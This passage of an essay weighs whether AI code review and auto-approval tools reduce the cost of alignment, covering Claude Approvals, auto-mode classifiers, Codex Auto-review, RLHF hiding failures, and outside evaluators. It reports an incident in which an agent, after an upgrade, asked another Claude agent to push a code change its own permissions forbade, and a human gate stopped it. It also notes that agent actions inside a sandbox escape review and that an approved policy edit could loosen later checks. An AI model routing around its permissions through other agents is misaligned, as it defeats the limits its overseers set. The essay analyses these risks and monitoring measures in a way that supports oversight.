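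*Anthropic Code Review Dispatches Agent Teams to Catch the Bugs* reported when Code Review launched in March 2026 that its agents "do not approve pull requests", so people made that decision. In November, Anthropic released a beta version of Claude Approvals, which can approve pull requests for them.

The customer's team writes an approval policy in ordinary language and stores it as a file alongside the code. Claude applies the policy to each change and either approves the change or sends it to a person. The policy can draw on Code Review's findings or on classifiers, which are models that sort changes into categories. The Tech Portal notes that if the team also turns on GitHub's automatic merging, a change can join the main code without human involvement. Anthropic says the reason is speed. In the announcement quoted by ITPro, the company says human approval is "easy to keep up with when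 people write every line", which is no longer how the Claude Code team works.

Anthropic advises customers to start with a single repository and to run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode before requiring its approval for merging. A policy can require human approval for certain kinds of change, GitHub's existing protections still apply, and administrators can switch the feature off. Anthropic also warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. The policy is a file in the repository, so a change that Claude approved could loosen the rules for later approvals. Teams should require a person to approve any edit to the policy.

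Anthropic takes further precautions with its own code. A classifier can require a person's approval even when a change's risk level doesn't. The company logs the reasons for every automatic approval. New AI reviewers start on probation, posting comments that people have to approve, and some codebases always require human approval. People still review critical changes to Claude Code by hand, Anthropic staff said in an interview published by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* adds that the team still wants people involved where expertise matters, such as legal review.

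These are substantial safeguards, but the usual signs that a company has removed too much human review are visible failures. Clinton cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19 percent of its pull requests automatically. Its deployment rate doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 percent. A human reviewer who caught one hidden login a year would have almost no effect on downtime, so replacing that person would appear to do no harm.

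Clinton also describes an incident at Anthropic that shows what human approval can catch. An agent that investigated faults in running software could read logs, write documents and post messages, but it couldn't change the code. After a model upgrade, it took the initiative to ask another Claude agent on Slack to push a fix. This would have bypassed the limit on its permissions, but a human review gate stopped it. The fix may have been good, in which case a reviewer that examined only the code would have had no reason to object. Clinton concluded that companies should restrict what agents can access, including other agents, rather than rely on the agents' instructions.

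Human review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, and @IT reports that Anthropic considers this one of review's two purposes. Automatic approval can let through a change that nobody has read. The team loses less knowledge where human review was already a formality, and ITPro reports that half of developers say they don't bother to check AI-written code.

### Whether better behaviour hides worse problems

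A commenter on AE Studio's 2024 post about negative alignment taxes argued that RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up failures. RLHF teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. If researchers then measure alignment by counting those actions, the model will look aligned almost by definition, and they may neglect the problems they can no longer see. The commenter wanted researchers to look instead at what AI does to society. Developers can use RLHF to train a model that removes spam accounts or one that runs them, and the commenter thought the spammer was easier to train.

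AE Studio agreed that RLHF was flawed and probably wouldn't work for much more advanced systems. It denied having claimed that RLHF's success meant alignment was going well. But it thought the objection was wrong about current models if the alternative was no RLHF at all, because models without such training would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or bombs.

Both sides can be right. Suppose an agent commits 100 alignment failures a month and a checker can recognise 90 of them. Training the agent against the checker removes 80 of those 90 and none of the other 10. The total falls from 100 to 20, as AE Studio would expect, but the checker now misses half of the remaining failures, up from a tenth. A developer who counts only what the checker reports will see a fall from 90 to 10 and may conclude that the problem is nearly solved.

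A reviewer that catches 90 failures in finished work gives the developer 90 examples to study, provided someone keeps them. If another agent repairs each one without recording it, the product improves but the developer learns nothing about why the failures happened. Even a complete record of a reviewer's comments may be missing some flaws, since OpenAI's 2022 self-critique study found that models could detect flaws their critiques didn't mention.

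### What safety work can reuse

The best case for the fifth premise is that money spent on product checks also funds tools, data and skills that safety checks need. Programming agents often stop to ask permission before they act, and customers want fewer interruptions. In Claude Code's auto mode, classifiers make these decisions instead of the user. One layer scans what Claude reads for planted instructions, and another checks what Claude does. Anthropic describes cases in which Claude was overeager and took initiative the user didn't intend, and says the classifiers should catch dangerous actions that "aren't aligned with user intent". Catching such actions is alignment work, and customers want it because it saves them time.

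OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. According to OpenAI, it evaluates requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as requests to use a blocked network connection or edit a file outside the permitted folders.

A developer can run the same kind of classifier on the agents that do its own research, and use the actions it blocks as examples to train a better one. Staff who plant malicious changes to test a product reviewer also gain the experience they need to test for sabotage by a model. Suppose a company spends $5 million on a code review system and needs another $500,000 to make it look for sabotage. Without the product, the safety check might have cost the whole $5.5 million, so its alignment tax is now much smaller, though still positive.

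Codex's Auto-review doesn't check routine actions inside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may work freely, so an agent could write the hidden login there without triggering a review. Auto mode is safer than turning off permission requests, but it may be less safe than reading every request carefully. Anthropic calls it a "middle ground between manual review and no guardrails".

### Checks inside training, and who performs them

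Product review checks a model's work after the developer has finished training it. Many alignment failures begin earlier, when a developer rewards the wrong behaviour during training, which customers never see. A clinic can buy a second reviewer for its appointment system, but only the developer can add a second grader to the training that produced the agent.

A grader from another company might notice bad behaviour that the developer's own models overlook. It is unclear whether any leading developer buys a rival's model for this purpose. A developer has even more reason to avoid a rival's grader than a rival's code reviewer, because the rival would see the outputs of an unreleased model, including its failures. Open models avoid that problem because anyone can download them. The Meta and Yale team that studied reasoning judges used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as its standard without having to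 show OpenAI its results.

In the best-known example of cross-checking between rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results. This exposed each company's models to a different developer's tests. According to the argument for a negative alignment tax, the market will supply this kind of variety. But the companies did this voluntarily, not as a sale, and they tested models that were already public, not models still in training.

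More recent promises could bring outsiders in earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledges followed a series of incidents in which AI systems had behaved improperly, so they were more likely a response to public pressure than to customer demand.

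The evaluators are mostly small non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* lists unanswered questions about who will fund them, how much access they will have and whom they will report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need a viable business model. This suggests that buyers are not already paying for the checks that alignment needs.

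Access may also depend on the company being evaluated. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided, with possible conflicts of interest. Researchers say test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world, so even an evaluator with full access may learn less than it hopes.

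### Whether better checking speeds up development

Even a check that catches the right errors could increase risk by speeding up AI development. According to Clinton, programmers at Anthropic who used several agents could move only as fast as people could review the code. If a change takes six hours to write and four to review, instant writing can raise output to at most 2.5 times its previous level, but automating the review as well removes that limit. Since Anthropic's main product is AI, the time saved may bring forward systems that nobody yet knows how to align. The commenter who criticised RLHF similarly argued that techniques that make AI more valuable encourage companies to build more of it. AE Studio replied that companies are racing ahead anyway, so it is better for them to use techniques that also improve safety. That reply is convincing if companies would have moved almost as fast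 without the technique, but it is weaker for automated review, because human review was slowing them down.
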